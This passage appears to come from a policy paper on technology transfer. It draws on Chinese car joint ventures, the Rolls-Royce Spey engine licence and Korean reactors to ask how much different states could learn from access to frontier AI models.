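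A working-paper version, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2023), *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades*, explains the method. The data cover 23 joint ventures, 12 Chinese carmakers that were partners in them and 7 that weren't, with ratings of faults and driver satisfaction for nearly every model made in China. BMW's joint venture with Brilliance, for example, made cars with strong engines. If Brilliance learned from BMW, the engines in its own cars should be better than the cars' overall quality would suggest. The researchers found this pattern, but it was weak. When a joint venture's model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, the Chinese partner's own models scored 0.087 standard deviations higher on it.

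Most of this knowledge seems to have spread through staff and suppliers. Engineers and other staff who moved from a joint venture to its Chinese partner could explain up to 54% of the effect, and shared suppliers up to 65%, though the two explanations overlap. Patent transfers hardly mattered, since only 27 of the more than 10,000 in the industry came from a joint venture.

The 8.3% leaves out what all Chinese carmakers learned from having foreign companies in the country, so the total could be much larger. Chinese models had 65% more faults than joint-venture models in 2001 and 33% more by 2014. The industry was catching up quickly, but owning half of a joint venture added little to what a Chinese company could learn without one.

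### Why some partners stayed dependent

Some of the car joint ventures dated from the 1980s. Three decades later, they still made most of the expensive cars, while their Chinese partners' own models competed mainly at the cheap end. A Chinese partner received half of the profit on the foreign models whether or not it learned to design a good car, which probably weakened its incentive to learn. BYD, which the study classes as having no joint venture, overtook Volkswagen in 2023 as China's best-selling car brand. It did so largely with electric and hybrid cars, where foreign companies' long experience with petrol engines helped them less.

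Even a rich and experienced company can fail to learn from a partner. General Motors ran a car factory in California with Toyota from 1984 to 2010. General Motors tried to spread Toyota's production methods to its other American plants but largely failed.

Jet engines show how long it can take to absorb licensed technology. In 1975 China licensed the Spey from Britain's Rolls-Royce. The Spey was a military engine from the 1960s, near the end of its service life. The Chinese company bought advanced machine tools and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for short courses. But it agreed to build only ten engines, six of them from British kits, because it expected to learn enough by taking samples apart.

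Cheung and colleagues report that Rolls-Royce's advisers were baffled. The advisers thought engineers could master an engine like the Spey only by producing it in series. The Chinese side kept them out of the factory and brought questions to their hotels. In the 1990s, China started to work more closely with Rolls-Royce. It certified its own version of the Spey in 2003, 28 years after the licence, and mass production began later that decade.

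China was also short of money and staff. Its spending on developing one of its main fighter engines over 20 years was about 5% of what a comparable Western programme would have cost. The Soviet Union began training Chinese engine specialists in the 1950s, but the split between the two countries in 1960 interrupted the training. Despite the long delay, China has since fitted its own engines to its newer fighters.

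### Conditions that predict absorption

The table compares the five cases on four conditions that seem to have affected how much the recipient learned.

| Technology | Practice in making it | Key parts | Home market | Pace of the foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains, China | Full production of four designs | Suppliers also licensed motors and brakes | The world's largest high-speed network | Gradual |
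| Su-27, China | 95 aircraft from kits | Russia kept the engines, radar and avionics | 200 aircraft planned | Newer fighters within a few years |
| Reactors, South Korea | Joint design, then a series of similar plants | Westinghouse supplied some for the first export | 12 reactors of one standard design | Gradual, with few Western orders |
| Spey engine, China | Ten engines | Rolls-Royce supplied six kits | Little funding | New engine generations before China finished |
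| Cars, China | Large-scale production, but of the foreign partner's models | Chinese and foreign brands shared many suppliers | The world's largest since 2009 | New models every few years |

Practice matters because much production knowledge is unwritten. A drawing shows the shape of a turbine blade, but workers learn from experience which small faults will make it crack. Korea's engineers designed reactors beside the supplier's staff and then built a series of them, so they had years to gain this knowledge. Chinese workers gained almost none of it from the ten Spey engines.

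Withholding a key part let the supplier keep some control. China needed Russian engines for years after it could build the rest of the fighter. But this restriction also gave China a reason to develop its own engines, much as the American refusal to share radar technology gave South Korea a reason to build its own radar.

A large home market gives a recipient bargaining power and a place to sell imperfect early products, but it isn't enough to create a competitor. Chinese carmakers that partnered with foreign firms had the largest market in the world but no strong need to become independent, while the Chinese rail ministry and the Korean government had planned for independence from the start.

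If a recipient takes 28 years to master an engine's technology, its suppliers will have newer designs by then. Reactor designs changed slowly enough for Korea to catch up.

These conditions are a rough guide, because five well-known cases can't show how much each condition matters or what the recipients would have achieved without a licence. Cheung and colleagues cite a rare attempt to estimate the effect of stolen technology. In 1985 the CIA judged that Western secrets shortened Soviet weapons research by up to two years for projects at an advanced stage and up to five years for those at an early stage. The CIA may have had reason to stress the threat, but the range is similar to Glaser's finding that outside help saved centrifuge programmes a few years.

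### Two kinds of AI recipient

A state with its own chips and AI researchers is in a similar position to South Korea in 1987. Its engineers have trained models before, so they can recognise which of a frontier model's suggestions are worth testing, and they have the chips to test them. Such a state could learn a lot from an API account, as Chinese laboratories have from American models' outputs. It would learn even more from training a model with the provider's staff, since joint design seems to have been the most effective part of the Korean agreement. A provider that wants to limit research acceleration should therefore restrict joint training projects and staff exchanges more tightly than ordinary use.

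A state with neither chips nor researchers would mostly remain at the import stage. Its hospitals could use the model and its programmers could write software around it, but a store of outputs or a manual on training methods would not let it build a frontier model. A provider could therefore give such a state generous access with little risk of creating a competitor soon. The state might object to remaining at this stage because, if Cohen and Levinthal are right, a country that skips early research may later be unable to use outside knowledge even when someone offers it.

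The distinction matters much less if the provider hands over readable weights, because even a state without researchers could rent computers and run the model immediately. It would need absorptive capacity only to build a better model.

AI may also help a recipient acquire the skills it lacks, because a model, unlike a licensed train, can answer questions about how to design its successor. A beginner may therefore need less time than the historical cases suggest, although even OpenAI's agents still often need help from skilled researchers.

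The speed of AI development favours the provider for now, because a model that a recipient absorbs slowly will soon be out of date. But if a treaty stopped frontier development, a patient recipient could catch up as Korea did.

A recipient's position can also change during a long agreement. South Korea's annual income per person was around $80 when it began to study nuclear energy in the 1950s, and it won its first export order for power reactors in 2009. If an AI access deal includes chips and training for local engineers, the provider would need to reassess the recipient every few years, because the chips and training could turn a beginner into a capable developer.
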